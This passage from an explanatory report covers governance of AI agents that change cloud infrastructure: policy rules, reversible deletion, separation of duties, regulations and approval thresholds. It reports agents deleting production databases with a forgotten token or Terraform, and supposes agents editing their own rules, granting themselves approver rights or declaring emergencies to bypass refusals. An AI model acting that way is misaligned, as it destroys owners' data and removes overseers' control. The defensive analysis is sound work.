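| PocketOS | This token may change domain names and nothing else | Railway's interface for programs | No, there was one volume |
| July 2026 | The agent's account may not empty or delete production tables | The database | No, there was one database |

Somebody could have written each of these rules beforehand, without foreseeing how the agent would go wrong. The policy engine can also apply them without information about the agent's reason for a deletion. This makes them easier to write than a rule that has to check whether a database is still in use.

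The rules have drawbacks. Teams that practise infrastructure as code often replace whole environments on purpose, so the first rule would need an override. The second works only if the hosting company supports the necessary token restrictions. The third would have blocked some repairs the developer wanted, unless the agent made them on a copy and a separate pipeline applied them.

The backup rule from the storage example would not have run at PocketOS because the agent sent its command directly to the host. A rule that searched commands for words such as "delete" or "drop" would have caught the PocketOS command but missed `prisma migrate diff`.

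Madden argues that warnings don't stop agents, because the error message often names the option that overrides the warning, as in "Use --force to run this command without user interaction". Prisma 8, the version Madden's article promotes, has no command for resetting a database and needs no shadow database. It also labels every planned operation that would destroy data, so a policy engine could refuse those operations without interpreting the command.

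These incidents are weak evidence that approval gates catch few bad changes, because none of them clearly involved a person looking at the deletion and approving it. A colleague who saw a proposal to delete a production environment might well have objected. Atlassian's accident is better evidence of a gate failing, since a reviewer did look at that script.

### How much incident reports can prove

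Halamish and Tokarev compiled the largest collection of such cases for Cyera, a company that sells data security. They gathered 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, had a model sort them, and reviewed the results by hand. They count 344 cases of damage by agents, 188 of which harmed an organisation directly without an outside attacker. They also list 65 deletions of data or code. But their three main categories add up to 218 cases, which matches neither the 344 nor the 188.

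Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these figures, because people don't report successful runs. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December. Greater use alone could explain such a rise, since agents that did ten times as much work and failed at the same rate would cause ten times as many incidents. However, Halamish and Tokarev suspect that companies keep many failures quiet, so the figures may be too low.

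The collections can't show how well approval gates or rules work either. When a gate or rule stops a deletion, there is no incident to report, so the collections contain mostly failures.

Several reports may also rest on a single source. The AI Incident Database lists three reports for the July reset, but one is the developer's own post and another gives the date as early August. Errors also spread. Mallett (2026) says in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that Anthropic operates Cursor, but Cursor is another company's product. The OECD's AI-generated summary, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), reports significant data loss.

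Companies also dispute the causes of outages. The Financial Times reported a second outage involving an Amazon AI tool. Amazon called the claim that the outage affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson then told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon. Fortune (2026) describes internal Amazon documents that listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents until someone removed the reference. Amazon says only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI didn't cause it.

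The PocketOS deletion shows that an agent can find and use a forgotten token, but not how often this happens.

### Making deletion reversible

A company can also make mistaken deletions less harmful, which doesn't require predicting them. The simplest method is deletion protection, a setting that makes the provider refuse to delete a resource until somebody turns the setting off. An agent that can change the setting can turn it off and then delete the resource, so the company has to reserve that permission for someone else. If the agent works through Terraform plans, a short rule can do this:

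```rego
package storage.protection

deny contains msg if {
    some rc in input.plan.resource_changes
    rc.change.before.deletion_protection == true
    not rc.change.after.deletion_protection == true
    msg := sprintf("%s must keep its deletion protection", [rc.address])
}
```

The line with `before` selects resources that have protection now, and the line with `not` is true if the plan would remove that protection. Deleting the resource also counts as removing its protection, because nothing then remains in `after`. Unlike the earlier backup rule, this one doesn't name a type of database, so it also covers Amazon's Aurora clusters. But it doesn't help a database whose protection nobody turned on. Deletion protection also only prevents deletion of the database itself, so it would not have stopped Prisma from emptying the tables in July.

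With delayed deletion, the provider marks a resource as deleted but keeps the data for a set period. Railway had a 48-hour delay for deletions made on its website but not for those made through the route the agent used, and has since extended the delay to that route. After its own accident, Atlassian promised delayed deletion across all its systems. In a November 2022 progress update, it said it had also reduced the number of services allowed to delete anything.

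A snapshot, which is a copy of a disk or database at one moment, is quick to make and restore, but deleting the original may delete the snapshot too. In March 2026, Claude Code deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, an online course platform, with a Terraform command. The owner lost two and a half years of students' work and the automated snapshots, according to *Claude Code wiped entire production database*, which quotes him. AWS restored the data, according to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*.

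A company can avoid this problem by backing up its data to a separate account where the agent's credentials can't delete or change anything. Railway's off-site copies served this purpose for PocketOS, although Crane didn't know about them while he was rebuilding bookings by hand. A company that backs up its data once a day loses about 12 hours of data on average when it has to restore a backup, and 24 at most.

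Restoring deleted data can still take a long time. No Atlassian customer lost more than five minutes of data, but some waited up to 14 days for their sites to be restored. Atlassian had practised restoring single sites, but not hundreds at once, and its first method took about 70 steps for each site. An agent can delete hundreds of resources in minutes, so a company should test whether it can restore that many at once.

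### A reversible version of the storage plan

The storage agent wanted to delete a database that no program had used for thirty days. The company could instead allow it only to retire databases:

1. A backup program copies the database to an account that the agent can't access and checks that the copy restores.
2. The agent stops the database, so anything that still needs it fails visibly.
3. The provider keeps the stopped database for a fixed period.
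4. If nobody has objected by then, a scheduled program deletes the database but keeps the backup for longer.

The length of the period matters a great deal. The finance report runs every 91 days and hasn't run for at least 30, so the next run is due within 61 days. If every day in that range is equally likely, the chance that somebody notices before the final deletion is:

| Period before final deletion | Chance that the report runs first |
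|---|---|
| 2 days | 3% |
| 7 days | 11% |
| 30 days | 49% |
| 61 days or more | 100% |

Railway's 48-hour window would have been long enough for PocketOS, whose customers noticed at once, but it would almost certainly be too short for the stopped database. Even a 100-day window would include an annual audit only about 30% of the time. The backup therefore has to remain after the stopped database is deleted, preferably for more than a year.

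Nobody has connected to the database for thirty days, so a backup made now would contain everything, and the finance team would lose some time but no data. The company would save less money at first because it would still pay for storage. It would also have to leave out of the backup any personal data that the law requires it to erase.

With this procedure, the rules no longer have to establish whether anyone will want the database again, because the company can correct a wrong guess later. The procedure would not help if the agent exposed the database to the internet. The company could close the connection and restore every record, but strangers might already have copied the data.

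## Who is accountable when no person signs

The fourth premise, that accountability is possible without a signature on each change, is stronger than it may seem. The main laws and standards require authorisation and independence but rarely require a person to decide on every change separately. A company that stops approving changes one by one still needs people to approve the rules, and it has to prevent agents and the people who instruct them from changing those rules on their own.

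### What separation of duties protects against

Suppose an engineer changes a supplier's bank details so that the company's payments go to the engineer's own account. The change does what the engineer intended. It passes every test, and a canary shows no errors because the payments go through. A reviewer who looks only for mistakes would find none.

Separation of duties makes this fraud harder because the engineer has to deceive or recruit a second person. It also limits what a thief can do with one stolen account, and it gives an honest engineer a witness if money goes missing. These benefits depend on who controls each step, so even a reviewer that caught every error wouldn't provide them if the person who wanted the change also controlled the reviewer.

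Agents make it easy to lose this separation without noticing. If Ana asks an agent for a change and then clicks Approve, she controls the whole process, even though the record lists two parties. Adding a separate AI auditor doesn't help if Ana can edit its instructions or ignore its verdict. If the security team runs the auditor and Ana can't overrule it, she no longer has full control. A policy engine has the same effect if another team controls its rules.

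A rule still separates duties less completely than a colleague's approval does, because Ana can make any change the rule permits. This hardly matters for server sizes, because she has little to gain from a slightly larger server. But a rule that let agents update suppliers' bank details would let her commit the fraud alone. Whoever approves a rule therefore has to consider what a dishonest person could do within it, as well as what mistakes an agent might make.

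### What the laws and standards require

Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a company listed in the United States to certify the company's financial reports, and section 404 requires management to assess its controls over financial reporting every year. Neither section mentions software changes, but auditors test how the company controls them because a bad change to a program that calculates revenue can misstate the accounts. They typically want evidence that someone authorised each change and that developers couldn't put their own code into production alone.

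The US audit regulator's standard also lets an auditor rely on an automated control tested in an earlier year if the control hasn't changed since and the company still has effective controls over program changes. This is encouraging for companies that use policy-as-code, but only if they can prove who changed their rules and when.

The payment-card industry's standard, PCI DSS, is more specific about changes. WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.1*, an unofficial copy of one clause, lists what every production change needs, including a reason, a record of its security impact, testing, a way to return to a secure state and "documented change approval by authorized parties". A later clause, also on WithPCI, separates roles so that only reviewed and approved changes reach production, though it makes some allowance for small teams. "Authorized parties" most naturally means people, but Requirement 6.5.1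 sets no limit on how many changes one approval can cover, so a company that wants to rely on standing approvals should ask its assessor first.

NIST's control CM-3 requires organisations to review, approve and record changes, and lets each one decide which types of change to control. The body that oversees this work must meet at set times or under set conditions, so people have to be involved, but CM-3 doesn't expressly require a person to make each decision. A different control in the same catalogue requires separation of duties.

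The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which is unrelated to the DORA research programme, applies to financial firms. Its detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024). Article 17 covers all changes to software, hardware, systems and security settings. It requires mechanisms to ensure that the functions approving changes are independent of those requesting and implementing them. The stated reasons are to maintain objectivity and prevent conflicts of interest, so better error detection wouldn't satisfy this requirement.

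"Functions" means parts of an organisation, and the Article doesn't specify whether one of them can approve changes through a program. A bank could argue that its risk team approves every server resize by owning the rule that permits it. The argument would fail if the engineers who request the resizes could edit the rule.

| Requirement | Person for each change | Independent approver | Evidence of authorisation |
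|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, but auditors usually look for one | Needed in practice, to support the yearly assessment |
| PCI DSS | Implied, though a standing approval may be enough | Separate roles, with an allowance for small teams | Required |
| NIST CM-3 | Not expressly required | Covered by a separate control | Required |
| EU Delegated Regulation 2024/1774 | Not expressly required | Required | Required |

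A company can meet all four through peer review, as DORA advises for separation of duties. Rules alone are less certain to be enough. These texts predate agents that make hundreds of changes a day, and an assessor or supervisor may read them more strictly.

### FedRAMP's move from permission to notice

FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for US federal agencies, is an example of a regulator giving up prior approval. Suppliers used to ask the government's permission before making significant changes to their services. A White House memorandum, quoted in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications*, called for a process that "does not require advance Government approval" but keeps the government informed. In February 2026, FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* announced that suppliers could send notifications instead of asking permission.

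The current rules, in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), date from June. They sort significant changes as follows:

| Type | Example | Notice to FedRAMP and agency customers |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Adding servers, ordinary patches, updating firewall rules | None |
| Adaptive | Replacing a managed database with a similar product | Within 10 business days after finishing |
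| Transformative | Moving large amounts of federal data to another data centre | Initial plans 30 business days before starting, final plans 10 days before, and further notices afterwards |

A change that alters the service's certification class still needs a new assessment. In an emergency, a supplier can act first and send the paperwork later. If a supplier is under a formal corrective action plan, FedRAMP can again require advance approval.

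Under these rules, the storage agent's two server resizes would be routine changes and need no notice. Deleting the database would probably be an adaptive change, so federal customers might hear about it two weeks after the deletion. Notifying customers afterward keeps a supplier accountable but can't prevent the data loss.

FedRAMP also counts firewall rule updates as routine because suppliers make them all the time, but a firewall change can expose private data without causing any error that a staged rollout would detect. A company that copied FedRAMP's categories to decide what its agents may do unsupervised would let them make such a change.

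FedRAMP removed the customer's approval but kept the supplier's. Each notification must include the name and title of the person who approved the change, the reason for it and a copy of the impact analysis. Suppliers must also keep records of how they classified their changes. The programme is good evidence that regulators will accept accountability without an outside signature, but weaker evidence that they would accept changes no employee had approved. Routine changes come closest to having no employee approval, since FedRAMP acknowledges that they are often fully automated and may happen without human intervention.

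The results are still unknown, as FedRAMP appears to have published no figures on whether incidents have become more or less common. It wanted most suppliers on its established certification track to adopt notifications by the end of 2026, and the rules become mandatory for them on 1 January 2027, with a grace period until June.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against trusting it automatically, override its output and stop it. For only some biometric identification systems does Article 14 also require people to confirm a result before acting on it. An agent could plausibly comply if it works within fixed limits and is monitored by someone who can stop it.

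Few infrastructure agents would fall under the Article anyway. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, lists three conditions from the European Commission's draft guidelines, which were open for consultation until 23 June 2026. The system must be a safety component, meaning it directly protects infrastructure from physical harm. It must help run critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. And the organisation using it must be designated by its government as a critical entity.

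This heading is narrow. In the European Commission's draft examples, an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud data centre is high-risk, but systems that handle trouble tickets or optimise a network are not. The storage agent could therefore delete a hospital's records without counting as high-risk under this heading, because the harm would come from lost data, not damage to the data centre.

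High-risk rules for critical infrastructure were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect that July postponed them, the National Law Review reports. They now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Companies deciding today how to supervise infrastructure agents will get more direct guidance from the financial or payment-card rules they must follow.

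### Advice from national cybersecurity agencies

Cybersecurity agencies have addressed agents more directly. On 1 May 2026, CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK (CISA, 2026). The full text, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), is advice, not law.

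The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks for now. They want a central policy engine to check each request when the agent makes it, because a permission checked only at start-up may be out of date by the time the agent uses it. They suggest requiring several agents to agree before any of them takes an action with moderate stakes. They want a person to approve high-impact actions in advance, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records.

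The agencies also want the people who design or operate the system, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. The rules then reflect human judgement even for actions that nobody reviews individually. They therefore support much of the fourth premise for routine work but reject the argument's conclusion for destructive changes.

### Approving the rule instead of the change

Suppose the company writes a rule for resizing servers. The agent may increase a server to at most twice its size, resize up to five servers a day, and add up to €200 a month to the bill. Ben, who is responsible for the servers, and Chidi, from the security team, approve the rule. Over the next three months the agent makes 400 resizes within these limits, and nobody signs them individually. Ben and Chidi authorised all 400 when they approved the rule.

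A pre-authorised standard change works the same way, except that it follows a documented procedure, while an agent chooses its own steps. The rule therefore has to limit the results, such as size, number and cost, rather than the steps.

Companies already let employees spend up to a limit without asking. US securities law recognises this practice by requiring listed companies to have controls that ensure transactions follow management's "general or specific authorization". The same principle applies to server changes, although the law covers only transactions.

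People can also review more carefully in less time by approving rules instead of individual changes. An agent that makes 200 changes on each of 250 working days makes 50,000 a year, and reading each for thirty seconds would take about 417 hours. If the company has forty rules, and two people each spend an hour on every rule once a quarter, the reviews would take 320 hours a year, or eight hours per rule.

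### Cases the rule's author did not foresee

A colleague who reviews a change can notice something odd about it, but Ben and Chidi can't do that for changes that don't exist yet. They may not know that one of the servers also runs the month-end accounts, which would fail on a smaller machine.

They can reduce this problem by judging the rule by the worst change it permits, not the typical one. If the worst case is a server that runs slowly until someone restores its old size, they can reasonably accept it without knowing when it might happen. If the worst case is a lost database, they need a narrower rule. They can also make the rule expire unless somebody reads it again, and have the policy engine send any change outside its limits to a person.

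Some harm will still come from cases nobody considered. Ben and Chidi should then have to explain whether the limits were sensible given what they could have known. That is fairer than asking why they failed to predict the particular accident.

### When responsibility spreads thin

Suppose a permitted deletion destroys records the company needed. Ana asked for lower costs. Ben and Chidi approved a rule that allows deletion when a database has an owner and a recent backup. Dana in IT added her name as owner without checking who used the data, and the backup turned out to be incomplete. Each of them played a small part in the loss, but nobody decided to destroy the records.

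Responsibility is also split among several parties in real incidents. At PocketOS, the founder created the token, an AI company supplied the agent, and the hosting company kept the backups on the same volume as the data. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that accountability is even harder to establish when several agents share a task, because each makes part of the decision and their separate logs can hide the cause. They advise organisations to state in their policies beforehand who is legally accountable and who owns the risks.

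For the storage example, this would mean naming one person who is accountable for each database, however a change is made, and one who is accountable for each rule. Dana's owner tag should also count as a signed statement, recorded with her name and the date, because the rule relies on the tag.

Responsibility can also spread across people when each change is signed. If a board of ten approves a change, each member can assume that another has read it. A single person who approves hundreds of prompts takes the blame for them despite having had no realistic chance of judging them all.

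Collecting signatures also takes a lot of work. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes a Morgan Stanley manager on an engineer who needed four tickets and 81 steps to complete the paperwork for one line of code. Fleming's *How regulated organizations accelerate through smart approvals* points out that firms that collect approvals by email or in meetings can fail an audit because nobody can find the evidence. Both articles involve companies that sell deployment or compliance tools, but a policy engine does produce more consistent records than a mailbox.

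### Who can edit the policy

An agent that can edit its own rules can approve any action, and it could do so without intending harm. For example, an agent told to cut storage costs might treat the refusal of its plan as a configuration error and change the rule to allow the plan.

The basic protection is to keep the rules in a repository that the agent can read but not change. The agent may draft an amendment, but two people other than the proposer have to approve it, including at least one from outside the team whose changes the rule governs. The policy engine loads only versions with both approvals. This restores separation of duties for changes to the rules, where it now matters most.

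Indirect routes need the same protection. If the repository accepts approvals from anyone in the `policy-owners` group, an agent that manages permissions could add its own account to the group. It could also tamper with the pipeline or the records the rules rely on. The joint guidance tells organisations to prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges. The European Commission's rules for financial firms go further in one respect by requiring firms to prevent any combination of access rights that could let someone get around controls.

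Two-person approval also fails if one agent can act as two people. Engineers often let an agent work under their own account because that is the quickest way to give the agent access. If Ben and Chidi both do this, one agent could approve an amendment as each of them, and the record would show approvals from two people. Each agent therefore needs its own identity, and the repository should refuse approvals from agents.

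Separate identities also help companies comply with payment-card rules. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) requires a unique ID for every user so that a company can trace each action to an individual. The requirement extends to system and application accounts. The record of an agent's action should probably include both the agent's ID and the person who gave it the task.

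Emergency exceptions are another way around the rules. The EU regulation lets firms approve emergency changes after making them, and the card standard allows shared emergency accounts for a limited time if management agrees. Companies should let only people declare emergencies, because an agent could otherwise declare one to get around a refusal.

Approving amendments can also become routine. If agents draft thirty a day, Ben and Chidi will probably start skimming them. The company can limit how many it accepts. If the policy language allows it, the company can also use an analysis tool to list what each amendment would newly permit. Approving rules works only if the rules change much less often than the infrastructure.

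### Records an agent cannot rewrite

Without signatures, the log becomes the main evidence of who authorised what. An entry for one resize might look like this:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-11-12T02:14:07Z",
  "agent": "storage-agent-17",
  "task_given_by": "ana",
  "plan_fingerprint": "9f2c...",
  "rule": "resize-within-limits, version 41",
  "rule_approved_by": ["ben", "chidi"],
  "decision": "allow",
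  "previous_entry": "c07a..."
}
```

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one character of the plan changes its fingerprint, so an auditor can confirm that the agent applied the plan the engine checked. The auditor also needs the version number because the rule may have changed since the check.

The last line makes tampering visible. If *eᵢ* is the content of entry *i* and H is the function that calculates fingerprints, then each entry's fingerprint is

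*hᵢ* = H(*eᵢ* ‖ *hᵢ₋₁*),

where ‖ means joining the two together. Because each fingerprint depends on the one before it, anyone who alters an old entry also changes every later fingerprint, and the log no longer matches itself.

Anyone who controls the whole log could alter it and then recalculate the entire chain. The company can limit this by copying the latest fingerprint every hour to an account that neither the agent nor its operators can change. An intruder could then rewrite at most the past hour of the log without creating a mismatch.

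Agents shouldn't be able to write to or delete these logs. In the joint guidance's example, an agent that installs security patches has broad access to files. A malicious employee asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs," and it does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

Even a perfect chain can't record an action that bypassed the policy engine, such as a delete command sent straight to the provider. The company therefore has to compare its log regularly with the provider's record of changes, and treat any change missing from its log as unauthorised until someone explains it.

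## Which changes still need a person's decision

Approving rules instead of individual changes saves people time, some of which they can spend on the few changes that deserve a separate decision. The companies that build and use agents disagree about which changes those are. A simple expected-loss calculation suggests that the choice should depend mainly on how much harm a mistake could do and whether anything would limit that harm afterwards.

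### Anthropic's advice on high-stakes changes

Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, then announced the same change for most of its Claude apps in October 2026. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That advice makes sense if the reviewer, unlike the people in Anthropic's own test, knows the system and has only a few changes to read. In that test, people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89%. Anthropic doesn't define "high-stakes" in its announcement, so each company has to decide which changes qualify.

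Some customers review an agent's finished work instead of each step. At Adobe and Nuro, agents run in auto mode and give engineers completed pull requests. Auto mode is also designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address. To take one of these actions, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

### Amazon's reported sign-off rule

Amazon seemed to move towards more human approval in March 2026, after its shopping website and app failed for nearly six hours in one of four high-severity incidents that week. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told junior and mid-level engineers in a briefing note to get a more senior engineer's sign-off for any AI-assisted change. Ars Technica presented this as a new rule in its headline, *After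 outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026).

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Both accounts could be true if the requirement already existed, or if Treadwell's group planned it and then dropped it. There seems to be no public record of whether the requirement took effect or still applies. Amazon has confirmed a different requirement, the peer review for production access that followed the Kiro outage.

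In the one incident that Amazon linked to an AI tool, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Human approval could have helped, because a senior colleague might have known that the wiki was out of date. But Amazon also said that its systems let a user's error have a broader impact than it should have (Nolan, 2026, *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*). If a reviewer approves a mistake, the approval does nothing to limit how far it spreads.

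The reported rule also decides which changes need approval by who wrote them and which tool they used. It would require a signature when a junior engineer uses AI to correct a spelling mistake, but not when a senior engineer uses AI to delete a database. Roytburg, citing CNBC, reports that Treadwell planned "controlled friction" for deployments to the most critical parts of the shop. That plan is better aimed because it depends on what a change could damage. A memo to Amazon's engineers, published in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), likewise tells them to judge their work by long-term outcomes.

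Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, has also argued against frequent approvals. He told The Register in June that people who approve agents' actions over and over start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job" (quoted in Hembree, 2026, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*). He prefers narrow permissions, automated checks and a separate identity for each agent, and wants the person who deployed an agent to be responsible for whatever it does. Hembree points out that Amazon sells agents and would profit if customers stopped reviewing every action.

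### Approval defaults of operations agents

AWS's Ops Agent, formerly called DevOps Agent, gained the ability to change resources on 25 August 2026. Customers have to turn this on, according to AWS's *What's new*. A person then has to approve every change, and AWS logs who approved it.

Takayama (2026) explains in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* that each approval gives the agent temporary credentials for one operation on the approved resources, so it can't reuse the approval for something else. In one test, the agent couldn't restore a missing firewall rule because AWS didn't yet support that operation. In another, it repaired a network route after Takayama clicked Approve. The agent won't delete resources even if a person approves, and AWS tells customers to delete them with their own credentials. Since December, customers have been able to run a repair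 plan one stage at a time, stop it and roll it back, according to AWS's *Document history*.

Microsoft has relaxed the default approval requirements for Azure SRE Agent. In October 2025, Microsoft said in *What's New in Azure SRE Agent* that by default the agent never changed Azure resources without explicit human approval. A new agent still starts in Review mode, but incident response plans and scheduled tasks now default to Autonomous. Microsoft explains that even in Autonomous mode, the agent asks a person for temporary access if it lacks a permission it needs. Narrow permissions can therefore restore some human control.

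| Agent | Default for changes to infrastructure |
|---|---|
| AWS Ops Agent | None allowed. Once a customer turns changes on, a person approves each one |
| Azure SRE Agent, when new | A person approves each change |
| Azure SRE Agent, incident plans and scheduled tasks | The agent acts, then reports |
| Claude Code, most plans | An AI reviewer decides |

Under these defaults, AWS's agent would wait for approval of the storage plan's two resizes and refuse the deletion. On Azure, by contrast, a nightly cost-cutting task would start in Autonomous mode. Microsoft says the agent can do anything a user can do through Azure's command line, so if its permissions covered the database, it could delete the database overnight and report the deletion in the morning.

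### Expected loss per change

Let *p* be the chance that a proposed change is bad and *d* the share of bad changes that a check catches. Let *e* be the share of the system that a bad change reaches before somebody rolls it back, and *C* the loss if it reached everything. The expected loss per change is

*L* = *p*(1 − *d*)*eC*.

Suppose *p* is 2%, slightly above the 1.6% of changes that caused incidents in the FCA's review of financial firms. Suppose also that staging stops a bad change after it reaches 5% of the system. The detection rates below come from Anthropic's test with planted commands.

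| Control | *C* = $100,000 | *C* = $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2,000 | $200,000 |
| A person alone | $1,730 | $173,000 |
| AI reviewer alone | $220 | $22,000 |
| Staging alone | $100 | $10,000 |
| AI reviewer and staging | $11 | $1,100 |

The 5% figure for *e* is optimistic. Meta's figures suggested that staging contains about 86% of bad releases for regular services and 68% for the largest ones. If the contained releases did no harm and the others did their full harm, *e* would be 14% for regular services and 32% for the largest. When *C* is $100,000, staging alone would then leave $280 or $640, which is worse than the AI reviewer alone. Staging and the reviewer together would leave $31 or $70.

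For an irreversible change to a single resource, staging doesn't help and *e* is 1, so the AI reviewer leaves an expected loss of $220. Adding a person as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, who caught 6 of the 116 commands the reviewer missed, would save about $11 of that. A person who caught half of the commands the reviewer missed would save $110. If *C* is $10 million, those savings rise to about $1,100 and $11,000. The one-half figure is an assumption, because nobody seems to have measured whether a system's owner would catch that many.

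A careful ten-minute review at $100 an hour costs about $17. Review is worth its cost *k* when *hL* > *k*, where *h* is the share of the remaining bad changes that the reviewer catches and *L* is the expected loss per change without review. If the reviewer catches half, *L* must exceed about $34.

| Change, after the AI reviewer | Expected loss | Saved by a careful person |
|---|---|---|
| Staged, *C* = $100,000 | $11 | $5.50 |
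| Irreversible, *C* = $100,000 | $220 | $110 |
| Staged, *C* = $10 million | $1,100 | $550 |
| Irreversible, *C* = $10 million | $22,000 | $11,000 |

Only the first row fails the test. A change that could cost $10 million deserves a person's attention even if the company can stage it. This supports Anthropic's choice of "high-stakes" over "irreversible" as the criterion.

### How much the rules have to catch

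No comparable detection rate exists for fixed rules, so the table below shows the expected loss for several values of *d*, with *C* at $100,000 and no AI reviewer.

| Share of bad changes that rules catch | Irreversible change | Staged change (*e* = 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $2,000 | $100 |
| 50% | $1,000 | $50 |
| 75% | $500 | $25 |
| 89% | $220 | $11 |
| 99% | $20 | $1 |

Improving the rules from 50% to 99% saves $49 on a staged change and $980 on an irreversible one. A company with limited time should therefore work first on the rules for changes it can't stage.

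For those changes, it can raise *d* almost to 100% by forbidding the whole category, as AWS does with deletions by its agent. But this also blocks good changes. An engineer writing for DZone tested AWS's content filters on 100 prompts for agents. When set strictly enough to catch every dangerous action, the filters had a false-alarm rate of 40% and even blocked requests to list resources. If an engineer needs five minutes to sort out each false alarm, that rate adds about $3.30 to the average change. That is worth paying to eliminate a $220 expected loss, but not for a routine change that could cost at most $1,000, where the AI reviewer leaves an expected loss of $2.20.

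*AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) describes AWS Greenlight, a service previewed on 1 December for companies whose agents spend too long waiting for people. Greenlight converts a company's guidelines into formal rules and uses mathematical proof to verify that agents will stay within them. If the proof covers everything an agent can do, *d* is 100% for bad changes that the rules forbid, but it is still zero for those that the rules allow. The company can't learn from the proof how many bad changes its rules allow.

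### What the model leaves out

The detection rates come from plainly dangerous commands. On the ambiguous operations tasks that Ji and colleagues wrote, auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority. With *d* at 19%, the expected loss on an irreversible $100,000 change is $1,620, and a person who catches half of the misses saves $810. In a more favourable test, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Auto mode missed 7% of them after Anthropic had strengthened it. At that rate, the expected loss would be $140, and the same person would save $70. The value of human review therefore varies more than tenfold and is highest when the danger depends on what somebody wanted.

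The formula also multiplies *d* and *e* as if they were independent. Suppose one bad change in ten is silent, meaning staging never detects it, as with a leak of private data. If the AI reviewer misses half of the silent changes and about 7% of the others, it still catches 89% overall, but the expected loss with both controls is $106 instead of $11. Almost all of that loss comes from silent changes that both controls miss.

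Averages can also hide a loss that would ruin the company. If a company with $5 million in the bank makes 100 irreversible changes a year, each with a possible loss of $10 million, and only the AI reviewer checks them, it has about a 20% chance of at least one such loss each year. Adding a person who catches half of the AI reviewer's misses reduces that to about 10%, which is worth far more to this company than the average saving.

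Finally, the model leaves out the cost of waiting. If an outage costs $1,000 a minute, five minutes spent finding an approver costs $5,000, far more than the $110 that a careful review saves on a $100,000 change. In an emergency, it is better to let an agent take a reversible step at once, such as restarting a program, and leave anything permanent to a person.

### Automatic, staged or decided by a person

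The calculation suggests three groups of changes:

| Group | When a change belongs here | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | The worst result is cheap and the company can undo it | Restarting a test server, adding a server within a budget |
| Staged | The worst result is expensive, but a small first stage would reveal the harm in time to undo it | New version of a web service, fewer servers for a busy one |
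| Decided by a person | Staging can't limit an expensive result, or the possible loss is so large that the remaining risk still matters | Deleting the only copy of some data, opening a private database to the internet |

A policy engine can sort most changes by whether they need a person's decision, but it has to check a change's details as well as its type. Closing a firewall port can go through a staged rollout, but opening the same port to the whole internet needs a person's approval. A Terraform plan shows which of the two the agent proposes. If the engine lacks the information to classify a change, it should send the change to a person.

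Changes to the controls also belong in the last group, even if they look small. Suppose an agent makes 50,000 routine changes a year, 2% of them are bad, and each bad change that isn't caught loses $1,000. If an amendment to the rules lowers the share of bad changes caught from 89% to 80%, the expected loss rises by $1.80 per change, or $90,000 a year. Changes to permissions, backups and logs can have similar effects.

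Repetitive work may need only one decision at the start. When customers set up a scheduled automation in FinOps Agent, AWS's agent for managing cloud costs, they agree to let it create tickets without further approval for each run. This is reasonable because a ticket is easy to close, but advance approval for deletions would need much tighter limits.

### Keeping the decisions few enough to read

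Adding minor requests to a person's queue can make the important reviews worse. Suppose someone decides on ten irreversible changes a week, each with an expected loss of $220 remaining after AI review. If they catch half of the bad ones, they save $1,100 a week. Now add 190 routine changes at $2.20 each, and suppose the person's attention drops to the testers' level and they catch only about 5% of the bad changes. They now read twenty times as many requests but save about $130 a week, roughly an eighth as much as before.

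A company could therefore set a limit, such as ten decisions per person per week. If requests exceed the limit, engineers should find out what causes them and change the system. They can often make the action reversible, for example by delaying deletions. They can also combine requests. AWS has published a design in which one agent diagnoses a fault, another edits the code, and a person approves a single pull request before deployment.

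The approval request should go to someone who has information that the checks lack, usually the owner of the data rather than the person who gave the agent its task. It should describe what the company would lose and ask a question that makes the owner think, such as "Which reports use this database?", instead of one they can answer with a click, such as "Approve deletion?"

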